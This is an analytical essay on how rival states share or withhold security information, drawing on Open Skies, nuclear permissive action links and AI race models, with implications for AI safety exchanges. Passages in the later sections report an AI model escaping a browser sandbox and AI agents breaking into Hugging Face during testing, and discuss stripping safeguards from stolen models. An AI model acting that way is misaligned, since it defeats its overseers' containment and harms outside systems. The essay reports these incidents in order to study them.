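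A Soviet refusal also helped the United States because American diplomats could contrast their openness with Soviet secrecy. In December 1955, the United Nations General Assembly voted 56 to 7 for a resolution that gave special emphasis to agreement on Open Skies. The political scientist James Marquardt argues in a book on American power that the United States routinely calls for military transparency to discipline its rivals, and so adds to international tension. His argument fits 1955 well, since the United States would have gained intelligence if the Soviet Union had accepted and sympathy if it refused.

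There is also good evidence that officials saw the plan as an intelligence programme, at least once Eisenhower had announced it. When Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs to work out the details, he told them to keep in mind both protection from surprise attack and the chance of obtaining "other information of great intelligence value". The CIA's *IAC Task Force on President's Proposal Proposed Terms of Reference* (1955) treats the flights as an addition to existing ways of collecting intelligence. The task force planned to start with the information the United States needed to detect an attack on its own territory, then widen the list until it covered the secret development of greater Soviet military strength. This went well beyond warning of an attack and came close to what Khrushchev had objected to.

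Trachtenberg is convincing about what American officials expected, but his evidence doesn't prove that Eisenhower hoped for a refusal. He recommends a study by Charles Appleby that takes Eisenhower's arms control policy much more seriously. Eisenhower could have wanted to reduce the danger of war while knowing that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union and that a refusal would also help him. Khrushchev did not have to decide which motive was strongest, because the photographs would have shown the same bases even if Eisenhower was entirely sincere, and later presidents would have had them too.

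### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, when the superpowers were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, the same conflict between assurance and spying became a dispute over the number of inspections. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit some of the sites, and each visit was also a chance to spy. Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

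Suppose, for illustration, that instruments pick up 20 suspicious events in a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. With three visits, they have a 60% chance of finding at least one of the five tests, and with seven visits, a 92% chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances are 15% and 35%. Neither government could calculate how much risk of cheating to accept in return for fewer foreign visitors. Daley calls both three and seven political judgements, and notes that the two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

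### How the 1992 treaty limited what visitors could learn

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989, partly to test whether the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev was really becoming more open. Lindley reports that some American officials were willing to give up some secrecy to get intrusive flights, while others put secrecy first. Soviet negotiators objected that the Americans had better sensors, and proposed a shared fleet of aircraft with one centre to process the data.

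The Treaty on Open Skies, which members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the former Soviet bloc signed in March 1992, dealt with these worries by controlling the equipment. Aircraft could carry ordinary cameras, video cameras, infrared sensors and one kind of radar, but nothing that intercepted communications. Each sensor had to pass certification and had a fixed limit on the detail it could record. For photographs, the limit was 30 centimetres, according to The Fulcrum. A seven-metre tank is about 23 times that length, so an analyst could recognise it but learn little about how it was built. Since the limit was the same for everyone, a country with better cameras could not use them to see more.

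The treaty restricted the flights in several other ways.

- Each country had a quota of flights that it had to accept. It was 42 a year for the United States and for Russia, 12 for the larger European countries and two for Portugal, though in 2006 the two largest members expected only four each.
- Visitors had to give 72 hours' notice and submit a fixed route after they arrived. Lindley says this left about 24 hours to cover up sensitive equipment.
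- Teams from both countries could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, and both flew on it.
- The host could insist that visitors use its own aircraft, which made it much harder for them to hide extra equipment on board.
- Both countries received the images, and any other member could buy a copy for little more than the cost of reproducing it.

Sharing the images helped smaller countries, and it also helped the host, which could see exactly what the visitors had recorded. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004), in *Open Skies*, say that shared access put all members on an equal footing. But the treaty didn't let a host declare part of its territory off limits. A country could use the 24 hours to shield a new radar from foreign cameras or to hide something it had promised not to have.

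Such an agreement can be much easier to reach when neither side starts with a large advantage in intelligence, as Hungary and Romania showed. Nearly 20,000 people had fought in clashes between ethnic Hungarians and Romanians in Transylvania in March 1990, but when talks on overflights began the next year, the two governments settled the main points in three days. They allowed each other four eight-hour flights a year. Lindley considers the agreement the clearest model for similar ones elsewhere. Neither country had spy satellites, so both could learn something from the flights. Both also wanted to show investors that the region was stable, which may have mattered as much.

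### Complaints and withdrawals

The larger treaty came into force only in 2002, after Russia ratified it. Members had carried out more than 1,500 flights by 2019, though that number doesn't measure how much they learned. Marquardt (2005), in *Open Skies Ahead?*, judged that the treaty contributed negligibly to building confidence and checking arms agreements. The United States and Russia already had satellites, so the flights were more useful to European countries that had none and would otherwise have had to rely on what the Americans chose to show them.

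By 2016 some senior American officers were complaining that the treaty required too much openness. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, found this surprising because openness was the treaty's main purpose. American officials also accused Russia of breaking the rules, for instance by limiting the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo added that Russia appeared to be using images from the flights to help it plan attacks on infrastructure, which was much the same complaint Khrushchev had made in 1955. Russia also had its own satellites, so it is hard to know how much the flights added to what it could already see.

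The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative research institute, said that Russian violations entitled the United States to leave the Open Skies Treaty, but also listed reasons to stay, including American ties with European allies. Defense Priorities' *Preserve arms control agreements that maintain a favorable balance of power* (2020) noted that news of the planned withdrawal came on 21 May 2020. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November that year, and Russia left on 18 December 2021. The historian James Cameron thought that Washington had misjudged the balance between transparency and security. His criticism is persuasive with regard to the allies, because they lost pictures of Russian forces that the United States could still get from its satellites.

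### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Countries also differ in how open they are about AI, but it is harder to say which is less open. Test results for leading American models are sometimes published before the models are released, and China's government publishes less of this kind of information, yet several Chinese companies let anyone download their best released models. China would probably reveal more new information if the two governments exchanged test scores for unreleased models, while the United States would probably reveal more if they exchanged the models themselves, because its companies keep theirs closed. The same terms could therefore favour either side, so negotiators would need to ask what each government would learn that it didn't already know.

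The treaty's fixed limit on detail would also be harder to copy for AI. A camera that records nothing smaller than 30 centimetres permanently leaves out smaller objects. But Daley warns that even a narrow report on the use of AI chips could reveal a laboratory's schedule when a rival combines it with data on electricity use, hiring and publications. A government would also have to consider what a rival might later learn from stored data using better AI systems.

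The comparison with Open Skies fails when an exchange of AI safety information includes technical methods. An aerial photograph of a bomber base shows an enemy where to attack the bombers but not how to build them, whereas a shared training method might teach a rival how to build a similar AI system.

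## How did the United States share nuclear safety devices without giving away weapon secrets?

A few years after Soviet leaders refused American cameras, the United States wanted the Soviet Union to copy its permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. A New York Times passage reproduced in Hot Air's *NYT* (2007) describes the PAL as essentially a switch in the firing circuit. Entering the numeric code starts a timer for arming and detonating the weapon. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting PALs to the weapons it kept with its allies in Europe, where someone might have seized one or fired it without the president's permission.

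A basic lock is easy to describe but fairly easy to defeat. A thief who needs ten seconds to try each four-digit code can try all 10,000 in about 28 hours. If the lock disables the weapon after ten wrong codes, his chance of success falls to 0.1%. He may then try to bypass the lock by rewiring the weapon, so designers have to put it deep inside, where he can't reach it without wrecking the firing system. The lock is then part of the warhead, and an engineer can't fully explain how it works without also explaining the warhead.

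The United States had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet nuclear weapons. An unauthorized missile launch by a Soviet officer would have killed as many Americans as an ordered one, and the United States might have retaliated before anyone could explain the mistake. The locks also would not have increased the weapons' range or explosive power.

Sharing the design still carried risks. A rival who understood an American lock might learn how to bypass it on a stolen weapon. The rival might also learn how to keep the United States from unlocking its own weapons in a war, for instance by jamming the messages that carried the codes.

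Better control might also encourage a country to deploy its weapons more dangerously, as American officials feared Pakistan would. Pakistan kept its warheads apart from their triggers and delivery vehicles, mainly to stop a confrontation with India from escalating too quickly. With good locks, its generals might have kept complete weapons ready to fire. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, argues that separate storage exposes the parts to terrorists, because people are constantly moving and reassembling them. Locks could therefore have reduced the risk of theft while raising the risk of a hasty launch, and it is hard to say which effect would have been larger.

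### Simple locks and complex ones

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States helped some nuclear states with safety and refused others, even though an accidental or unauthorised explosion anywhere would threaten everyone. Ding argues that much depends on how complex the technology is.

A government can share a simple device as a general idea. Once Soviet engineers heard that a coded switch could block the firing circuit, they could design one for their own weapons without seeing an American warhead. Sharing a complex device also requires tacit knowledge, so engineers from the two countries have to work together. Because the device has to fit a particular weapon, they can hardly discuss it without revealing something about that weapon. Ding therefore expects states to share complex devices only where their engineers already have established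 contact.

He compares four episodes.

| Recipient and period | Technology | Contact between engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The basic idea of a coded lock | Little | The United States shared the idea |
| China, 1990–99 | Modern locks built into warheads | Growing, but restricted | The United States withheld them |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern locks built into warheads | Little | The United States withheld them, but gave training and equipment |
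| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex methods of keeping warheads safe and secure | Close | The two countries worked on them together |

The United States could share the idea with the Soviet Union without a meeting between engineers. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. Soviet officials could read what the locks were for without learning how to build or defeat an American one. This matches the Times's account of earlier American practice, which was to share "ideas — but not technologies". RAND says the United States shared the technology itself with the Soviet Union, which seems to overstate what happened in these years. The speech shows what the Americans disclosed, but not whether Soviet engineers learned anything new from it.

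The Russian case involved much closer contact. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, first visited its Russian equivalent in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed. Americans feared that weapons, nuclear material or unpaid experts would end up abroad. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two countries' scientists found that working together on fundamental science could lead to work on more sensitive subjects. They also met as peers, since the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. Before working on warhead safety, they agreed on security guidelines. They then concentrated on procedures and general techniques, which let them avoid specific designs.

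### What China asked for and what it got

Chinese specialists asked for help with PALs in 1982, well before the period that Ding studies. They made the request to Harold Agnew, another former director of Los Alamos, when he became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew took it back to Washington, but officials at the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak, because the treaty mainly forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and China counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it had tested a bomb in 1964.

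By 1994 the Los Alamos specialists had a clearer idea of why China might need help. They concluded that its designers had concentrated on making weapons reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. A warhead is one-point safe if an accidental detonation of its conventional explosive at any single point causes no significant nuclear explosion. China's warheads apparently were not one-point safe, and they also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident.

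Hecker recommended weapon safety as one of four subjects for cooperation, but the State Department limited the initial work to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material. The most important result was a demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998, where specialists showed Chinese officials how to combine the equipment for guarding nuclear material and accounting for it. This fits Ding's argument well, because Americans can explain how to protect a storeroom without knowing the design of the weapons inside, so Chinese officials need not describe them.

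China may have got locks for its nuclear weapons even though the United States refused to help. Hecker and his colleagues suggested in 1994, only as an opinion, that Russia might have helped with them. If they were right, by refusing, the United States kept very little from China and gave up a chance to influence how China controlled its weapons.

### Why a recipient might refuse

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Bush administration debated whether to give it PALs. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes the Times as saying that the administration decided not to, although the United States had earlier helped France and Russia with sensitive nuclear security matters. Agence France-Presse attributes the decision to "legal restrictions". The treaty was a stronger argument against sharing PALs with Pakistan than with China, because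 Pakistan did not count as a nuclear-weapon state.

But the Pakistanis had doubts too. According to the same report, they suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn the weapons off. The suspicion was reasonable, because the device is designed to stop a weapon from working. To rule out a hidden code, Pakistani engineers would have had to understand the whole lock, including details the United States wanted to keep secret. Protecting the design more closely therefore gave Pakistan less reason to trust it. Sharing only a general idea avoids this problem, because the recipient builds its own lock.

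Accepting help could also expose the recipient's own secrets. The United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, and *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* says the money went on training and equipment. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) describes a debate in Washington over whether Pakistan had made this help less effective by refusing to reveal critical details about its arsenal. Pakistan had good reason to hold back, since knowing exactly where a country keeps its warheads and how it guards them would help an enemy attack them.

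China's experience suggests that this danger was real. When Agnew visited Lop Nur, his hosts let him take home some rock from the drilling, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse. The type of rock affects how strongly an underground explosion shakes the ground, so the samples could help Americans estimate the power of Chinese tests from a distance. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker says that the Chinese knew this and still gave the group extraordinary access. Perhaps they thought that what they could learn from the visitors outweighed the risk.

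### Does complexity explain the difference?

Ding studied only four cases, which he chose himself. Their outcomes also broadly match the political climate. Russia in the 1990s was weak and fairly friendly. China was under suspicion after it crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, and Pakistan had just defied the United States by testing nuclear weapons. Politics alone might have been enough to predict which of these three countries would get help, without any knowledge of the locks.

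The Soviet case is harder to explain this way. Between 1961 and 1963, when the Berlin Wall was built and the Cuban missile crisis took place, US relations with Moscow were far worse than relations with Beijing or Islamabad would be later. The United States still described its locks in public. This may have been politically easy because a speech needed no agreement with the Soviet government, but that is largely Ding's point about simple devices. China's failed request in 1982 also supports Ding's argument, although it falls outside the period he studied. The United States and China were cooperating against the Soviet Union at the time, so a bad political climate can't explain the refusal.

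Hecker's history is harder to reconcile with Ding's account of China in the 1990s. American and Chinese weapons scientists already knew each other by then. Chinese delegations had visited Los Alamos, and in October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, whose director had written to him beforehand about friendship and further exchanges. The US government then put the programme under an oversight group from six government bodies. According to Hecker, most officials in the group worried about Chinese spying and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Los Alamos followed the rules and lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

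In this case, politics helped determine how much contact there was. Ding may be right that engineers can't share a complex device without contact, but that doesn't explain why a government allows contact with one country and restricts it with another.

The exchanges with China's weapons laboratories ended in 1999, after a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing designs for America's most advanced nuclear warheads. Relations between the two governments later improved, and in 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell called them the best since President Nixon's first visit, but the laboratories didn't resume their work together. A Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The American official in charge of the laboratories could get his government to agree that the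 cooperation had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. Qian and his colleagues insisted partly for personal reasons, because many people in China had believed the Cox Report and looked down on them as thieves.

So friendly relations and willing engineers were not enough. After the Cox Report, American politicians had little to gain from saying anything good about the exchanges. More recently, competition between the United States and China has derailed official contact on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, although experts from both countries still met near Beijing in July 2026.

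Hecker promoted the exchanges, thinks that ending them was a mistake, and ran the laboratory that the Cox Report made notorious, so he is not a neutral witness. But much of what he describes, such as the rejected requests and the long argument over Qian's letter, does not depend on his judgment about ending the exchanges.

### What else can engineers learn from each other?

Ding's answer to the problem of complex devices is contact between engineers. But if engineers need to work together to pass on tacit knowledge about safety, they may pass on other tacit knowledge as well.

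Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors cared more about how American laboratories worked than about what American weapons contained, because a particular secret soon loses its value, while a good way of doing research can last. China later rebuilt its main weapons laboratory as a modern scientific institution, much like the American ones. The laboratory also set up a graduate school, partly so that experienced weapon designers could pass on their tacit knowledge now that China no longer tested weapons. The school had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. A rule against showing visitors classified documents could hardly have stopped them from noticing how Americans trained young scientists or checked computer models against experiments.

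It's not clear how much of this came from the exchanges on nuclear security. Chinese scientists also learned American methods at universities, and Hecker gives much of the credit to those who trained in the West and returned. He also argues that the exchanges gave the United States an early look at Chinese weapons research, an advantage it lost in 1999.

The worst known leak seems to have come from spying. In 1999, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for American intelligence and concluded that China had obtained secret information about several modern warheads by espionage. The panel thought it more likely that China had used this information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts separately, noting that they could help with the safety and control of nuclear weapons, but Congress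 was not receptive.

### Which AI safety measures could states share as an idea?

The distinction between simple and complex devices is useful for AI, but it can't settle every case. Incident reporting, for example, is a simple measure. A government can tell a rival that its developers must report serious failures to a regulator by a fixed deadline, and the rival can write a similar rule without seeing anyone's model. The rival's officials will still have to work out details, such as which failures count, but they can do that themselves.

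A test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is more complex. The basic idea can be stated in a sentence, but a good test is hard to build, and even Zero Energy had a faulty router setting after five months' work. Elicitation also depends largely on practice, and a joint test would show each side something about the other's systems. If Ding is right, rivals are unlikely to manage a joint test until their testers have worked together on less sensitive problems.

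The central idea of RLHF, the method of training on people's ratings, is easy to explain, so by Ding's distinction a state could share it without close contact. But RLHF differs from PALs because it also makes the product better, whereas the idea of a coded lock did not make Soviet bombs more powerful. A government can therefore judge from a safety measure's simplicity how easily a rival could adopt it, but not whether it would regret sharing it.

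Jason Matheny, who became president of RAND in 2022, has called for a permissive action link (PAL) for AI. The aim makes sense, since states would benefit if their rivals kept dangerous systems under firm control, but a PAL would be the wrong design to copy. Someone who steals a warhead has to defeat the lock on that one object, whereas someone who steals a copy of an AI model's files can try to remove its restrictions at leisure, then pass the result to anyone else. A warhead also doesn't look for a way past its own lock, whereas OpenAI's Astra escaped from a web browser's protective sandbox during testing. Finally, a PAL only controls who can use a weapon, so an AI equivalent would not stop a model from behaving dangerously for an authorised user.

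The history also suggests a rival would be unlikely to accept a finished lock. A control built into the most advanced models would probably be complex, and its designers would need to know those models well. The United States refused to share locks like that with China and Pakistan, and Pakistan feared what might be hidden in them. A Chinese company would have even more reason to distrust American code inside a model it planned to sell or supply to the army. A government could more easily do what McNaughton did in 1962 and describe a principle in public, for example that no single employee should be able to copy a powerful model or switch off its safeguards. Other countries' engineers could then work out how to apply it to their own systems.

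## Does knowing who is ahead make a race more dangerous?

A government can describe a principle in public, as McNaughton did in 1962, without showing how good its own systems are. But a rival may learn from test results who is ahead, even if it learns nothing else. People who oppose sharing test results usually assume that revealing who is ahead harms the state that reveals it, and often that it makes the race more dangerous for everyone. These are separate claims. In the late 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union might have calmed American fears by proving how few long-range missiles it had, but it would have looked weak.

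### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses how careful to be, from s = 0 (no precautions) to s = 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

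A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which can outweigh any difference in capability when µ is small but often can't when µ is large.

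The model has three versions. In the first, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. For each version, Armstrong and his co-authors work out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. With two teams, the winner's safety is as follows, up to a maximum of 1.

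| What the teams know | Winner's safety |
|---|---|
| Neither capability | µ / 2e |
| Only their own capability (private information) | c / (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities (public information) | Δ / e, where Δ is the gap between them |

When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it expects to win anyway. A weak team takes more risks, but it wins only if its rival is even weaker.

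With public information, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its chance of success then equals that lower safety level. If the laggard stays behind, its expected payoff from the leader's success is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for the laggard whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep s at or below Δ/e to stay ahead.

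Here is what happens with two teams when e is 1 and µ is 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Disaster risk, private information | Disaster risk, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

In the close race, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.9 if it knew only its own capability. Once both teams know that their capabilities differ by only 0.2, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2. In the lopsided race, the leader takes a needless risk if it doesn't know how weak its rival is, and can take full precautions if it does. On average, public information does more harm in close races than good in lopsided ones.

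In the same examples, disclosure harms the leader only when the race is close. With e at 1, the leader's expected payoff is the chance that its AI works. Public information cuts this from 0.9 to 0.2 in the close race but raises it from 0.6 to 1 in the lopsided one. A state that is far ahead should therefore want its rival to know the size of its lead, provided the rival learns nothing about how to close it.

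Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. In their formulas, however, public information sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, and with enmity (e) and the importance of capability (µ) both set at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. At that level of enmity, public information remains safer until µ reaches about 1.7. They suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it secret otherwise. They also note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

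Complete ignorance is the safest condition in the model, and in the example above it removes the risk entirely. The paper described AI researchers in 2013 as close to this condition, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. But a company that has just tested a model like Astra knows a good deal about its own capability, so the realistic choice is now between private and public information.

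### When the weaker side can still win

A close race is so dangerous in this model because the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. Two states face the same choice between safety and speed, but the one that is behind can still win by luck. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

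exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

The effect is easiest to see for two states that know they are exactly equal. In equilibrium, each chooses a safety level of 2/(em), again up to a maximum of 1. With e at 0.9, both are completely safe when m is 2, but their safety falls to 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.11 when m is 20. When luck largely decides the outcome, a state gains too little from cutting corners to justify the danger.

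States that can't see each other's capability react less to changes in decisiveness. Much of the danger then comes from weak states, which suspect they are behind and gamble to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, private information is riskier than public information when m is below 6 and less risky when m is above 6.

Making both states' capabilities public lowers the average risk when a small lead has little effect on who wins. It raises the average risk when a small lead almost guarantees victory and the states are bitter rivals. The effect in a particular race also depends on the gap the states discover, since they compete less when it is wide and harder when it is narrow.

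Openness can add very little danger to a decisive race, in which the higher score always wins. At these values of e and µ, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49% for both private and public information.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confidently people predict progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to win. The steady growth in METR's time horizons suggests that AI progress is fairly predictable, and therefore that the race is decisive. But AISI wrongly expected that no model released in 2026 would beat Zero Energy.

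Enmity (e) in the model also includes how much a state would be harmed by losing, as well as hostility. It is high if losing the race would badly damage a state's security, and low if the prize is only something like a slightly better fighter jet. If rivals keep catching up within months, losing an AI race may do less harm than the talk of winning it suggests. Similarly, Daley thinks agreements between rivals to warn each other of large training runs are most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that did expect this would have little reason to take part.

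Both models assume that the two states' capabilities become public together. Neither covers the case where AISI publishes a score for an American system, and a Chinese laboratory learns about its rival without revealing anything about its own unreleased systems. The basic versions also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that states become less careful overall, whatever they know about each other. That version seems closer to AI, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, well before anyone had won the race.

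A wide gap doesn't always make a race safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the same research found that a larger gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. A state that knows how far behind it is may gamble out of desperation.

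Knowing the gap can also help rivals bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, which also models technology races, a laggard sometimes agrees not to pursue one technology if the leader shares other discoveries. Such a bargain is hard to arrange if neither side knows who is behind.

### When a state gains by showing its strength

A state that knows it is ahead still has to decide whether to reveal its lead to its rival. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) studies this choice for military capabilities that depend on secrecy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains that a tank still works after the enemy has learned about it, but a method of disabling missiles may become useless once the enemy finds and repairs the flaw it exploits. A state can't deter anyone with a method it keeps secret, but it may lose the method by proving that it works.

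In the International Security podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin Long describes how states can choose whether to reveal a capability. A state should be more willing to reveal one if it has other ways of doing the same job and if the adversary would be slow to respond. It should hide one that is both irreplaceable and easy to counter. The choice is less clear when only one of these is true.

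In the 1960s, American methods of tracking Soviet missile submarines gave the United States a rare warning of Soviet preparations for war. Officials kept the methods secret because they thought the Soviets could easily counter them. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, and his accomplices then revealed the methods to the Soviets. The Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and began keeping its submarines near home, where its own forces could protect them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that this also suited a long-standing Soviet preference for defence, so the leak may not explain all of the change.

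By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to find Soviet submarines, and admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They were now confident that the Soviets would have great trouble building submarines quiet enough to avoid detection. One former policymaker told the researchers that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American military industry and convince them that it was too high to climb. Long thinks this worked fairly well, though he doesn't cite Soviet evidence in the interview.

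Long thinks peacetime is the best time to reveal a secret capability. In a major war, a state will use theAI capability instead of revealing it. If the state reveals it in a crisis, the adversary may back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. In a long peacetime competition, revealing it is more likely to bring a lasting gain, for instance by persuading the rival to spend money on something less threatening. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* says the United States did this successfully when it revealed its B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft.

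A state can also show what a system does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe how American officials let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were a real threat but apparently fed them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes suggests that a navy could show how far away it can hit a ship without releasing technical data about the missile. He adds that a weapon too secret to practise with may perform badly when needed.

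### Would a visible AI lead deter, provoke imitation or invite sabotage?

A software flaw discovered by an AI system is like the American submarine secret of the 1960s, because a rival that learns of it can quickly remove the advantage. The ability to find such flaws is harder to counter, because a rival that repairs one flaw still faces a model that can look for another. A government that wants to deter cyberattacks therefore has more reason to reveal this ability than any particular flaw.

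Deterring a rival from competing at all is harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests as displays of strength that might deter competitors, but the Soviets held their test in 1953, only a year after the Americans. A lead of several months in AI looks more like that gap than like the insurmountable lead that American admirals wanted to show the Soviets, so the rival can see roughly what it would take to catch up.

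A visible lead can provoke imitation. The United States initially underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave little priority to launching an American satellite quickly. He changed course after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. An American satellite launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January 1958.

Emery-Xu and colleagues present Sputnik as a case where public knowledge of a small gap made a race more dangerous, though they accept that the space race was probably less dangerous than other technology races. Sputnik clearly shows that a public success can speed up a rival, but it is weaker evidence that the rival became less careful.

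Fear of attack gives a state a better reason to hide its progress. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret partly because it risked isolation or retaliation if others found out. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals didn't start a race in response. Secrecy protected it only partly, since American suspicions led to an embargo on nuclear fuel.

Revealing when an AI system will be ready may be more likely to provoke sabotage than revealing how well it scores on a test. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a state completes a weapon predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is arming. A rival has little reason to act on any particular day if it learns that the leader scored 20% higher on a test, but it has more reason if it learns that a system it considers decisive will be ready in three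 months. OpenAI's announcement that a large training run had restarted on 28 August was closer to revealing a schedule, although it gave no completion date.

Emery-Xu and colleagues review earlier research which found that states seen as weak tend to arm in secret to get better terms in negotiations. States may also prefer to hide their capabilities even when this makes war more likely. A lagging state may therefore refuse to exchange safety information even when the exchange would make both sides safer.

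### What silence reveals

Rivals can draw conclusions even when a government publishes nothing. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on nuclear fission for two years. He wrote to Stalin that all three countries must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme.

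Flerov had a personal reason to notice, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which atoms split without an outside trigger. Igor Golovin, an associate of Kurchatov's, thought the lack of any American response to the discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. Herbert York reported Golovin's view in his history of the hydrogen bomb, as quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books.

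Flerov could infer much from the missing papers because physicists rarely hid their work. When the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep his ideas about chain reactions secret in the 1930s, British scientists found secrecy in science "entirely alien", according to Physics Today (1976). The silence was probably less complete than the library's account suggests, since Emery-Xu and colleagues say that American, Soviet and German scientists were still publishing major fission results as late as 1942.

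Flerov's letter was only one influence on Stalin, who started a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943. A summary published with a letter from Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet bomb project, says that both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports on the secret British and American work prompted him to act. Flerov could infer from the silence that a secret project probably existed, but not how well it was going. He drew the same conclusion about Germany, which never built a bomb.

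Silence can also make a state look weaker than it is. Return to the rival who thinks a large gap and a small gap equally likely, and expects an announcement with probability 0.8 if the gap is large and 0.2 if it is small. An announcement raised its belief in a large gap to 80%. If no announcement comes, the probability of a large gap is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

so silence cuts the rival's belief from 50% to 20%.

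A state that wants to look strong can face pressure to publish even mediocre results. Suppose its score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. If it says nothing, others assume the average, 60, so it would publish a score of 80 or 100. Others then realise that a silent state has 60 or less, and assume 40. A state with 60 now gains by publishing, which lowers the assumed score to 30, so a state with 40 gains by publishing too. Only the lowest score stays unpublished, and everyone can guess it.

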